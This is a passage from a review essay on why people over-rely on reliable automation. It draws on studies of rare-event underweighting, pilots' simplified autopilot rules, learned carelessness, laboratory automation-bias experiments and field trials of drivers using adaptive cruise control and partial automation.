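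Hertwig and colleagues call this underweighting rare events, meaning that people choose as if the events were less likely than they are. They suggest it could help explain why parents and doctors disagree about vaccines. A parent may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, while a doctor has vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure result. A new owner who has just read the warning about stationary vehicles might differ in the same way from someone who has driven the car for a year.

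They give two reasons for the underweighting. One is that people take small samples. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times in all, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Small samples make this more likely than seeing the event too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a distribution in which an event has a 10% chance, about 392 will see it less often than the expected two times, and only 323 will see it more often. What the students saw strongly affected their choices. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

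Drivers face the same difficulty, since 78% of them would see no failure in their first 50 uses. After those 50 uses, the learner with a uniform prior allows for this by expecting a failure rate of 1.9%, while a driver who takes the record at face value expects zero.

The other reason is recency. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half, the later half predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier half only 59%. People who give more weight to recent events will usually underweight rare ones, because a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently. For example, a driver who judges ACC only by its last 20 uses will see a perfect record about 90% of the time, whether she has used it 50 times or 5,000.

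Researchers have disputed how much of the effect is psychological. Fox and Hadar proposed in 2006 that people underweight rare events because of sampling error, meaning that they saw fewer of these events than the true odds would predict. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error does not fully explain the underweighting. The dispute matters for automation because sampling error shrinks with use, while the effect of recency does not. If Fox and Hadar are right, a driver who has used ACC thousands of times should have a fairly good idea of how often it fails.

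The experiment measured choices, not beliefs. Hertwig and colleagues expected people to underweight rare events even when they could estimate the probabilities accurately. A driver might therefore tell a researcher that ACC fails once in 200 uses and still drive as if it never fails. The comparison with driving is loose, though, because the students were playing for small sums and the rarest event they could meet had a probability of 1 in 40, far higher than that of many automation failures.

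### How rarely used rules fade

The gambling experiments are about how often something happens, while Denis Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, tried to explain how people lose track of where a system fails. He was explaining a finding by Nadine Sarter and David Woods that skilled airline pilots had surprising gaps in their knowledge of cockpit automation. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results* (1998), he wrote out 44 rules that govern when four modes of a Boeing 737 autopilot arm, engage and disengage, and proposed two ways pilots simplify such rules in memory.

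In what Javaux called frequential simplification, a rule that a pilot seldom uses leaves only a weak memory, and a condition that is nearly always true drops out of the rule. For example, pressing the ALT HOLD switch makes the aircraft hold its present altitude unless the autopilot is already following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. Pilots press the switch on most flights, but almost never on the glideslope, so they come to remember only that "pressing ALT HOLD holds the altitude". When air traffic control asks for a level-off late in the approach, a pilot may press the switch repeatedly without effect.

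The other process is inferential simplification, in which people notice a pattern across several rules and apply it to a case that doesn't fit. In several climbing modes, the 737's autopilot levels off automatically as it nears the selected altitude. Pilots extend this pattern to the go-around mode, which they use when they abandon a landing and climb away. But in that mode the autopilot levels off only if the target altitude is more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around begins and the stabiliser trim is in a suitable position. These conditions are usually met, and go-arounds are rare, so both kinds of simplification leave the pilot with the same wrong rule. If either condition fails, the aircraft keeps climbing through its target altitude, and a pilot who relies on the simplified rule won't check whether it has levelled off.

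A driver could simplify a rule about ACC in the same way. The full rule might be "ACC brakes for the vehicle ahead, provided it has detected that vehicle moving". The condition is met on 199 of 200 uses, so the driver forgets it and remembers only that ACC brakes for the vehicle ahead. She no longer tracks the two cases separately, even though ACC won't brake when the condition isn't met. In a study of drivers new to ACC, Walker and colleagues likewise report that limits drivers never encounter on the road drop out of their mental models.

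Javaux's evidence is suggestive. The account fitted most of the difficulties that instructors and earlier researchers had described, but this is a weak test because Javaux already knew about many of them. In several cases it also predicted difficulties that nobody had reported, and instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena then confirmed them. However, Javaux estimated how often pilots met each rule by interviewing instructors, admitted that this was inaccurate, and called the results preliminary, with experiments on pilots still to come.

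### Learned carelessness

People can also stop guarding against a limit they still remember. The psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt called this learned carelessness in a 1997 paper. Taking a precaution takes time or effort, so someone who has done it many times without a hazard appearing is tempted to skip it. Skipping it saves the effort, and usually nothing bad happens. That reward makes them more likely to skip it again. Raue and Schneider (2019), in *Psychological Perspectives on Perceived Safety*, summarise the resulting belief as "everything is fine and will remain fine".

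If a system fails once in 200 uses, skipping a check saves effort and does no harm 199 times out of 200. Skipping it isn't foolish on any one of those occasions, and sometimes the check isn't worth making.

Lüdtke, Osterloh and colleagues (2010), in *Cognitive Modelling of Pilot Errors and Error Recovery in Flight Management Tasks*, built this process into a simulated pilot. The pilot had to change the aircraft's route, send the change to air traffic control, and check the reply for altered altitudes before engaging the new route. The replies hardly ever contained any. After ten repetitions, the program merged two steps of the procedure into a shortcut, so the simulated pilot stopped looking at the display and recalled "no changes" from memory instead.

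The shortcut did no harm until a fuel pump failed and the aircraft had to stay at or below 10,000 feet. Controllers then sent a route with an altitude of 11,000 feet. The simulated pilot accepted it without looking, and the aircraft began to climb. The pilot noticed only later, during routine monitoring, and noticed even later in a version where there was also an approaching thunderstorm to watch.

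Lüdtke and colleagues also ran a version in which any system failure switched the simulated pilot from routine to deliberate control. This pilot went back to the full procedure and caught the wrong altitude. The correct procedure had been in memory all along, so teaching it again would not have helped. A signal that the flight was not routine did help, but a silent failure gives no such signal.

These results are predictions from a program designed to become careless, and Lüdtke and colleagues had not yet compared them with the behaviour of human pilots. The figure of ten repetitions is therefore weak evidence of how quickly people become careless. The approach is still useful to designers, because a computer search for automation surprises needs the user's mental model as input, and a simulation can generate one. In *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*, Lüdtke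 and Möbus (2005) let a simulated pilot's correct procedure degrade, then searched for the errors that the degraded version could cause with the autopilot of a Piper Cheyenne, a small turboprop aircraft.

Skipping checks can also distort what a person learns about how often a system fails. Suppose a user can detect failures only by checking. If he checks one use in ten and counts all the others as successes, he will eventually estimate the failure rate at 0.05% when it is really 0.5%. The lower estimate gives him a reason to check even less.

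### What the accounts predict about long use

These processes can all operate in the same person, but they lead to different expectations about what happens as use continues.

| Process | After long use without a failure | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with all uses pooled | Expected failure rate falls slowly | It rises, then falls slowly again |
| Small samples | Neglect of failure is worst early on and lessens as users meet failures | The estimate moves closer to the truth |
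| Recency | Neglect of failure persists however long the use | Caution rises sharply, then fades within a few dozen uses |
| Simplified rules | Users forget limits they never meet, and assume the usual rule applies | They remember the limit they met, but not the others |
| Learned carelessness | Users drop precautions but can still describe the limits | Precautions return, especially if skipping one did harm |

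Researchers need to test what people know as well as watch what they do to tell these explanations apart. If long-term users can no longer say that ACC may ignore stationary vehicles, Javaux's account looks right, and reminders should help. If they can say so but no longer cover the brake, recency or learned carelessness is more likely, and reminders may do little. Researchers can separate those two by checking whether people drop tiresome precautions before easy ones, which learned carelessness implies and recency does not.

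*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that failures of an automated aid affected people more strongly than experience of the aid working well. This may not be evidence of bias, because the learner who only counts also responds more strongly to failures. After 200 perfect uses, another success lowers her expected failure rate from 0.495% to 0.493%, while a failure raises it to 0.985%. To show that people overreact, an experiment would have to find that their caution rises more, or fades faster, than the count justifies.

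## Laboratory experiments on monitoring reliable automation

In a laboratory, researchers can decide when the automation fails and record what the user looks at. On the road, a researcher studying adaptive cruise control (ACC) that fails once in 200 uses will observe few failures, and will seldom know whether the driver was checking at the time.

In most of these experiments, the participant does some tasks by hand, such as keeping a simulated aircraft on course, while automation monitors a set of gauges or diagnoses faults. Occasionally the automation misses a fault or misdiagnoses one. The gauges still show the correct information, so the participant can catch the failure by checking them. Researchers call it an omission error when the participant overlooks a problem because the automation raised no alarm, and a commission error when the participant follows incorrect advice from the automation.

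### Watching gauges while doing other work

The experiments that established complacency in the laboratory used a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use the simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine detected a constant percentage of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

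After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed than those whose automation had changing reliability. This result does not compare high with low reliability, but a good commercial product resembles the condition in which reliability was both constant and high.

A plausible explanation is that users check automation less when they are confident of what they will see, though this goes beyond the data, which cover detection and not participants' predictions. When reliability is constantly high, each glance at the gauges confirms what the user already expected, and her tracking suffers while she looks away from it. When reliability alternates between high and low, clusters of failures keep recurring. A user who judges by recent events has little time to forget them, so she remains uncertain enough to learn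 something from checking the gauges.

When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the reliability schedule made no difference. They could evidently recognise a malfunction when they attended to the gauges. With three tasks, they lacked attention to spare, so a better understanding of the automation would have helped them only if it had led them to look at the gauges at different times.

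The user of a very reliable system may encounter only one failure, rather than the repeated failures in those sessions. Molloy and Parasuraman tested that case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Each participant did a simple monitoring task, a complex one alone, or a complex one combined with other tasks. In the simple and combined conditions, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of the half-hour session than when it came in the last ten. People who did only the complex task performed equally well in both periods.

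Twenty minutes of faultless automation might have lulled the participants, but boredom could have had the same effect. The decline on the simple task looks like the ordinary loss of vigilance that comes from watching for a rare event. The complex task was perhaps interesting enough to hold people's attention when they had no other task. A first failure is hard to catch in any case, because nothing in users' own experience suggests that one is coming, so they can expect it only from what others have told them.

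Twenty-four people rode six times in a simulated car that stopped at every stop sign, and then once more in a car that failed to brake for one. Eighteen pressed the brake pedal before the stop line, and the other six pressed it late or not at all. Those six had reported more trust in the car, on average, than the rest. But the experimenters had told everyone that the car was fully self-driving and would stop at intersections, and nobody rode in a less reliable car for comparison, so the six may have trusted the car because of what they were told rather than because of the earlier rides.

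### Following a wrong diagnosis

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin studied automation that gives advice. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within set ranges. When a part failed, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and, in most versions, listed what to do about it. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They had to divide their attention between this work and two small tasks, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared.

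In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues taught 56 engineering students to diagnose every fault by hand, and all of them passed a test on the procedures. The researchers told those who would have an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and got the nineteenth wrong.

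Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. It made no significant difference whether the aid only named the fault or also carried out the repair.

These students knew that the aid could fail, knew how to check it, and had been instructed to do so. Seven of the 18 skipped part of the check. The other 11 called up every reading they needed but ordered the wrong repair, even though the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

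In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the students had decided how to respond to a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid, six of them after checking incompletely. Of the five who had checked everything, only one could report the contradiction, and he gave no clear reason for ignoring it. Three of the others said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, although it was much lower. They had apparently seen the reading they expected instead of the one on the screen.

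Only a handful of people made this mistake, and the researchers questioned them after they had committed to an answer, which might have affected their memories. Still, all but four of the 77 students who caught the error could recall every reading they had checked. The comparison between recognised and predicted state can therefore fail even when the user looks in the right place at the right time and knows what the reading should be.

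### Hearing about failures and meeting them

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing an aid's failures adds anything to a warning that it might fail. The researchers told all participants that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half used an aid that detected all ten faults, and the other half used one that raised no alarm for two of the ten.

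Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Failing to acknowledge a fault before a reading had gone well out of range counted as an omission error.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings called up per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
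| Omission error at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Omission error at the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before a repair | about 60% | about 60% |
| Commission error at the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Training with missed alarms made participants watch the gauges more and make far fewer omission errors at the first missed alarm than those who had only been warned. Experiencing that failure brought the warning-only group nearly level by the second. But missed alarms did not make either group more careful about diagnoses, and about three-quarters of all participants accepted the false diagnosis.

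Bahner and colleagues summarise earlier work by the group with the reverse arrangement, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Participants afterwards checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked at the gauges no more often when there was no alarm. People seem to form separate expectations about an aid's alarms and its advice. This is sensible, since one can be reliable when the other is not, but it means that demonstrating one kind of failure teaches people little about the others. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every main function.

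The two groups also had different evidence about how often the aid failed, so the experiment doesn't show that people have to experience a failure to believe it can happen. Someone who started from a uniform prior and updated only on the counts would expect the aid to miss 8% of faults after seeing it catch ten out of ten, and 25% after seeing it miss two of the ten. Participants who got the warning were told that failures might occur, but not how often. A third group, told that the aid would miss about two faults in ten, would help separate the effect of experiencing failures from the effect of knowing their rate.

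During training, participants wrote down every fault they found, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their records after each 20-minute unit so that they would know about the alarms the aid had missed. A driver whose ACC fails silently without consequences gets no such feedback. The experiment also had only 23 usable participants, so each omission rate comes from around ten people.

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues provides stronger evidence. The aid gave half of the 88 students a false diagnosis at the start of the session. It gave all 88 a false diagnosis at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students who were seeing the aid fail for the first time followed this final diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail before (4.5%).

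The length of the run of correct diagnoses had no significant effect. Among students who had not seen the aid fail before, six of 22 followed the false diagnosis after a short run and three of 22 after a long one, the opposite of what would happen if carelessness built up gradually. For this aid, whether users had ever seen it fail mattered more than how long it had been working well.

An early failure sharply lowered the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they did not check less as their trust returned. Throughout the session they looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not seen a failure. A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off. These results don't show whether the extra checking would last for months, since the longest condition lasted two hours.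 If caution depends on recent experience, it might last for 20 uses but not 200.

### Practice, instruction and expertise

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information, occurs in teams as well as individuals and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

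Practice probably does not prevent over-reliance because most of it is with automation that works. Experts have seen the automation succeed more often than novices have, and skill at the manual task does not make them monitor the automated one.

Training can greatly reduce commission errors without eliminating them. In Manzey's later experiment, one well-timed failure cut them from 20.4% to 4.5%. Instruction looks less effective, since every participant in the Berlin experiments received a warning and many still made the error it described. But those experiments compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience, and had no group without a warning, so they can't show that the warning was useless. They also didn't test more specific instructions, such as telling participants which faults the aid was likely to confuse and which reading would tell those faults apart.

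The rate of commission errors also varied widely across the group's experiments. Between about 20% and 75% of participants who had never seen the aid give a false diagnosis followed the first one they received. An employer cannot use any single figure from this work to predict how many operators would do the same in a real control room.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several tasks cannot look at everything at once. If one display rarely shows a problem, the best way to divide attention may be to check it only occasionally, and someone who does this perfectly will still miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher must show that the person checked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

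A simple rule captures the idea:

check when p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the automation has failed, L is the loss that a check would avoid, and c is the loss from checking, in time, effort or neglect of other tasks. Suppose the system fails once in 200 uses, an unchecked failure loses 100 points and each check loses 1. Then p × L is 0.5, which is less than 1, so skipping the check is better on average.

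Now suppose, as with the stationary vehicle and ACC, that the failures all come from one condition in which the system always fails. In that condition p is 1 and p × L is 100, so skipping the check is badly wrong. Over 200 uses, the possible policies cost:

| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every time | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Never check | 0 | 100 | 100 |
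| Check only in the condition where the system fails | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A user who knows only the overall failure rate does best by never checking, and loses 100 points. A user who also knows the condition in which the system fails loses 1 point. The better mental model makes her safer and saves her effort, provided she can recognise the condition in time to act.

The harm from a missed failure (L) and the effort of a check (c) can matter as much as the probability of failure (p). At one failure in 200, checking every time is worthwhile if L is more than 200 times c. A collision is surely worse than 200 glances at the road, so the argument for skipping checks is much stronger for a spelling corrector than for a car.

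The rule also explains some behaviour that an observer might call learned carelessness. With L = 100 and c = 1, a user should check while she thinks the chance of failure is above 1%. If she starts with a uniform prior on the failure rate and updates it only by counting successes and failures, she should stop checking after roughly a hundred uses without a failure.

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) reason similarly about gains and losses in *A Framework of Automation Use*. They define misuse as relying on automation when ignoring it would give better results, and disuse as ignoring it when relying on it would give better results. In the experiments they describe, people looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three-quarters of a second. When people saw a computer's verdict before answering, they were more likely to err by accepting a wrong verdict than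 by rejecting a correct one. In other experiments, they saw the verdict only after answering, then chose whether their own answers or the computer's would earn them canteen coupons. Even among those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers.

Manzey's group answered Moray and Inagaki's objection by measuring the checks themselves. They worked out which readings a person should look at to verify each diagnosis, and compared these with the readings participants looked at. Bahner and colleagues found that participants checked 60% of the relevant readings on average. Those who later caught the false diagnosis had been checking 89%, compared with 49% for those who followed it. Because the participants who followed it were already checking less beforehand, this is better evidence of complacency than the missed failure alone.

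But the standard treats a complete check as the right amount, whether or not it was worth the effort. It may also have been too strict. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, but still looked at about 93% of the essential ones. They also checked slightly less when checking took more work, which is consistent with the rule. They completed 97.6% of the essential steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest.

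Relying on the aid helped these students on average, even though it made them much more likely to get the one unusual fault, the nineteenth, wrong. They got almost all of the first 18 faults right, and 24 of the 42 students also got the nineteenth right, so about 98% of their answers were correct. Students without an aid got about 91% right.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation where automation handles one of the tasks, and calculates which way has the lowest penalty. The best pattern of looks was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people using automation with constant, high reliability had a pattern with a higher penalty than necessary, which answers the objection.

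Under the checking rule, a lower p justifies fewer checks only if it brings p × L below c. In a short session, p × L probably exceeds c at both levels of reliability, because even good automation has to fail fairly often for the researcher to learn anything. That would explain why reliability made no difference to the best pattern. The result therefore may not carry over to a system that fails once a year.

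It is harder to argue that the students who looked at the readings without taking them in were monitoring rationally. The rule assumes that a check always catches a failure. If checks catch only half of failures, p × L has to be more than twice c before checking is worthwhile, and if the user takes nothing in, checking is never worthwhile. Those students made the effort to call up every reading and gained nothing from it. Their clicking makes sense only if they did it to satisfy the experimenter, who had told them to check.

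## Studies that follow drivers over repeated use

The laboratory sessions lasted about two hours at most, but people keep a car for years, so some researchers have followed the same drivers over days, weeks or months. These studies can show whether drivers' knowledge, trust or attention changes with use, but seldom why. After a month with adaptive cruise control (ACC), a driver may know more about it, trust it more and no longer find it novel. If she now looks at her phone more often, any of these changes could be the reason.

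### What drivers learn and forget

*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) followed 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC). They read the owner's manual and then drove a car with ACC along the same route ten times within two months. Their trust rose steeply at first, levelled off after the fifth drive (a total of 185 km and about three and a half hours), and did not decline afterwards.

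Trust, acceptance and learning all followed the power law of learning, in which each further session adds less than the one before. A simple version is:

gap from the final level after n drives = gap after the first drive × n⁻ᶜ

If c were 1, the gap would shrink to a half after two drives, a fifth after five and a tenth after ten. Trust would still be changing on the tenth drive, but too slowly to notice.

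Three and a half hours gave the drivers very little time to learn about rare failures, so their trust must have settled based mainly on the manual and how ACC behaved in ordinary traffic.

Limits that drivers had read about in the manual but never met on the road also tended to disappear from their mental models, as Javaux's account of rarely used rules would predict. Repeating one route probably made this worse, but commuters also repeat their routes. Beggiato and colleagues recommend that cars remind drivers of the limits periodically. Walker and colleagues are more hopeful about experience. They think it can also improve drivers' inferences about situations they have not met. For example, a driver who has seen ACC lose track of the car ahead on a tight bend might guess that the same could happen over the crest of a hill.

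All 15 drivers had read the manual, so the road study can't show what difference reading it made. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems had addressed this in a simulator experiment published in 2013. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, also reports the experiment. They gave each of three matched groups of 17 people a different description of the same ACC. One description was correct, one left out problems that would occur, and one added problems that never would. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway three times over six weeks. They also did a visual task throughout each drive, and the researchers took slower performance on this task as a sign that a driver expected trouble.

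| Description | Mental model | Trust | Work on the visual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matched the system from the start | Rose steadily | Slowed before possible problems |
| Left out real problems | Moved towards the correct group's | Fell steadily and did not recover | Slowed only on later drives, after drivers had met the problems |
| Added false problems | False problems tended to fade | Started lower, then rose steadily | Drivers became less wary by the second drive |

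This experiment is unusual among studies of repeated use because the researchers controlled what people knew at the start. The groups were matched and used the same system, so the descriptions are the most likely cause of the differences between them. Drivers who knew about a problem shifted their attention before it arose, while the others had to experience it first. This is good evidence that accurate knowledge can reduce over-reliance, at least over three drives and for problems that drivers encounter. However, the measure is indirect because the researchers had told everyone to keep doing the visual task, and drivers who slow down on an assigned task might not put down their own phones.

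The group with false warnings is less encouraging. Their caution was already fading on the second drive, after only 56 km without the problems they had read about. They were right to relax, since those problems did not exist. But a driver with a true warning about a rare limit has the same experience at first. She can't tell from an uneventful drive whether the manual was wrong or the limit just hasn't come up yet, so the process that corrects false beliefs also makes drivers lose caution they still need.

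Some drivers never form a correct belief about a limit. Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, lent a Tesla Model S to ten commuters in Iowa for a working week. The commuters had two training sessions and were to use Autopilot, which steers and controls speed, only on the divided highway between two cities. Nine of them then answered questions about what the car would do in situations that, for the most part, they had not encountered.

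Eight of the nine said that drivers should not use the system on ice. Only two knew that it would not respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights. Two said they did not know, four thought it could handle all three, and one thought it could handle roundabouts and red lights but not intersections. The car had an early version of Autopilot, so the right answers may differ for a newer one. The researchers did not question anyone before the week began, so the mistaken drivers may have held these beliefs all along, but a week on the highway had done little to correct them.

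### Six months with a new car

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed 39 drivers aged 25 to 65 who had each bought their first car with ACC within the previous six weeks. The researchers tested the drivers' understanding of ACC at the start and after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 weeks. The drivers also reported each week their mileage, how far they had driven with ACC, and anything the car had done that they did not understand. Two dropped out because they kept failing to send these reports, leaving 37.

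The assessment had 20 true/false statements and three scenarios. Eight of the 23 questions dealt with what ACC does, such as whether it holds the set speed when the lane ahead is clear or steers to keep the car in its lane. The other 15 dealt with its limits. One true statement was that ACC "may not correctly detect stopped vehicles in your lane". In one scenario, drivers had to explain how ACC might behave when they followed a car around a curve with another car nearby. A good answer mentioned that ACC might lose the car ahead or detect the wrong one.

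After each true/false statement, drivers rated their confidence from 1 (none) to 4 (high). The researchers divided the average rating by 4 to get a percentage, so a driver with no confidence in any answer would score 25%.

| Week | Correct on what ACC does | Correct on limits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
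| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

New owners already knew most of what ACC does, and they knew no more about this after six months of use. Their knowledge of its limits improved by about eight percentage points, nearly all of it in the first eight weeks. This gain is uncertain, since chance alone would produce a change at least as large about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). Owners' confidence in their answers rose by almost 14 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. After six months, the average owner still got about a third of the questions on limits wrong.

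The averages conceal large differences between owners. Carney and colleagues sorted the 37 into four groups by their final scores and confidence.

| Group | Owners | Final score | Change in score | Final confidence | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and confident | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 | 93.6% | +19.2 |
| Strong but unconfident | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 | 75.0% | +2.8 |
| Weak but confident | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 | 89.8% | +18.5 |
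| Weak and unconfident | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 | 71.1% | +8.9 |

The 12 owners with weak but confident models are the most worrying, because they knew slightly less at the end than at the beginning but had become far more certain. Norman's calculator user was careful because she knew her understanding was incomplete, and these owners had lost that reason for caution.

But the changes in score are limited evidence of improvement, because the researchers formed the groups from the final scores. An owner who happened to do well on the last assessment would be placed in a strong group and appear to have improved. The strong but unconfident owners began at about 62.5% and the weak and unconfident ones at about 62.8%. The later gap between them is probably partly real, but chance in the final scores also contributed to it.

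Differences between cars may also have affected the scores. The assessment used one set of correct answers, based on a typical ACC, but the owners had bought various models with different limits. An owner whose car reliably detected motorcycles might have learned this from experience and lost a mark for saying so.

### Scores and driving

At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator at the University of Iowa. Nine others could not take part because of COVID-19 restrictions, and a technical fault ruled out one more. The simulated ACC was based on the one in a 2019 Toyota RAV4. The owners first learned its controls and practised for 20 minutes, then drove for about 40 minutes and encountered six edge cases. The researchers analysed responses to three of these, in all of which ACC did nothing to help:

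- The car ahead moved left and revealed a slow motorcycle. ACC ignored the motorcycle and accelerated towards 70 mph.
- The car ahead moved left and revealed roadworks in the driver's lane.
- After about six minutes of steady following, the car ahead drifted towards the right-hand shoulder. ACC stopped detecting it and sped up to 70 mph.

In most cases, traffic in the left lane made it hard to swerve around the obstacle. The researchers measured how long each driver took to brake or begin steering.

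Owners with higher scores on the final assessment did not respond significantly sooner in any of the three events. Carney and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small sample. With 27 drivers, a correlation has to be about 0.38 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.3 in size for the motorcycle, but only about 0.03 for each of the other two events, which show no sign of such an effect.

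Carney and colleagues then compared these owners with drivers from their team's earlier experiment, in which the researchers had used screening and training to form one group with weak mental models and another with strong ones. All three groups had met the same edge cases. The owners' scores fell between those of the weak and strong groups, but their driving did so less neatly:

| Event | Result |
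|---|---|
| Car ahead drifts to the side | Owners and the strong group both responded faster than the weak group, with no significant difference between them |
| Slow motorcycle | The strong group responded faster than both owners and the weak group |
| Roadworks | The strong group responded faster than the weak group; owners did not differ significantly from either |

Six months of ownership therefore left drivers with less knowledge than a short but thorough introduction to ACC had given the strong group. When the researchers pooled all three groups, drivers with higher scores responded faster in every event. They take this as support for a link between knowledge and performance. However, the groups also differed in other ways, including how the researchers had selected and trained them. If the strong group is fast and the weak group slow, the pooled data will show a correlation even if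 scores make no difference within any group. Scores and response times were not clearly correlated among the owners, whose knowledge came from ordinary use.

Nobody had tested the owners in the simulator at the start, so the study also can't show whether six months of use made them faster or slower.

### What drivers do with their hands and eyes

Other researchers have recorded behaviour week by week without testing what drivers knew. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) treated using electronic devices and taking both hands off the wheel as signs that drivers had disengaged. Ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with ACC and Pilot Assist, a partially automated system that adds continuous lane centring to ACC. With Pilot Assist on, drivers were more likely to be disengaged later in the four weeks than earlier. In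 the later period, they were also more likely to be disengaged with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually.

The size of the change reported in early press coverage is unreliable, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, later found errors in how the team had coded the Volvo video. According to the correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the team recoded all the footage, recalculated the results and left out a second car, a Range Rover Evoque, whose data had not gone through the same checks.

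*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 29 volunteers in three groups. In weeks three and four, drivers in all three groups were more likely to be distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. The two groups of ten had become more disengaged with Pilot Assist since the first two weeks, while the group of nine was highly disengaged from the start.

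Reagan and colleagues had not expected this last result. They suggest that the nine drivers may have driven a lot on roads where Pilot Assist worked well, and so relaxed sooner. This fits the idea that people respond to what they have recently seen. But the team gathered its data over three years, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, and tested more than one version of the automation. The nine might have differed from the others in their cars' software, their roads or their temperament, and samples this small can't show which of these, if any, explains the result.

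The trials provide fairly good evidence that many drivers become less attentive to driving as they get used to partial automation, but no evidence about whether those drivers had forgotten the system's limits. Carney's owners became more confident over six months, and most of Reagan's volunteers became more distracted over four weeks. This doesn't show that confidence led to distraction, because any two things that rise with use will correlate. To connect forgetting with distraction, researchers would have to test the same drivers' knowledge and observe their behaviour throughout, then check whether the drivers whose knowledge faded were the ones who began looking away.

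A drop in effort may also be harmless. In research published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, drivers responded to signals while driving, as a measure of their workload. At first they seemed to work harder with partial automation than without it, perhaps because they were watching the system closely. After six to eight weeks of practice, their workload with the system on had fallen, at least on undemanding roads. Knowledge tests like Carney's would not explain this fall, because drivers could find the task easier either after learning what needs watching or after they stop watching.

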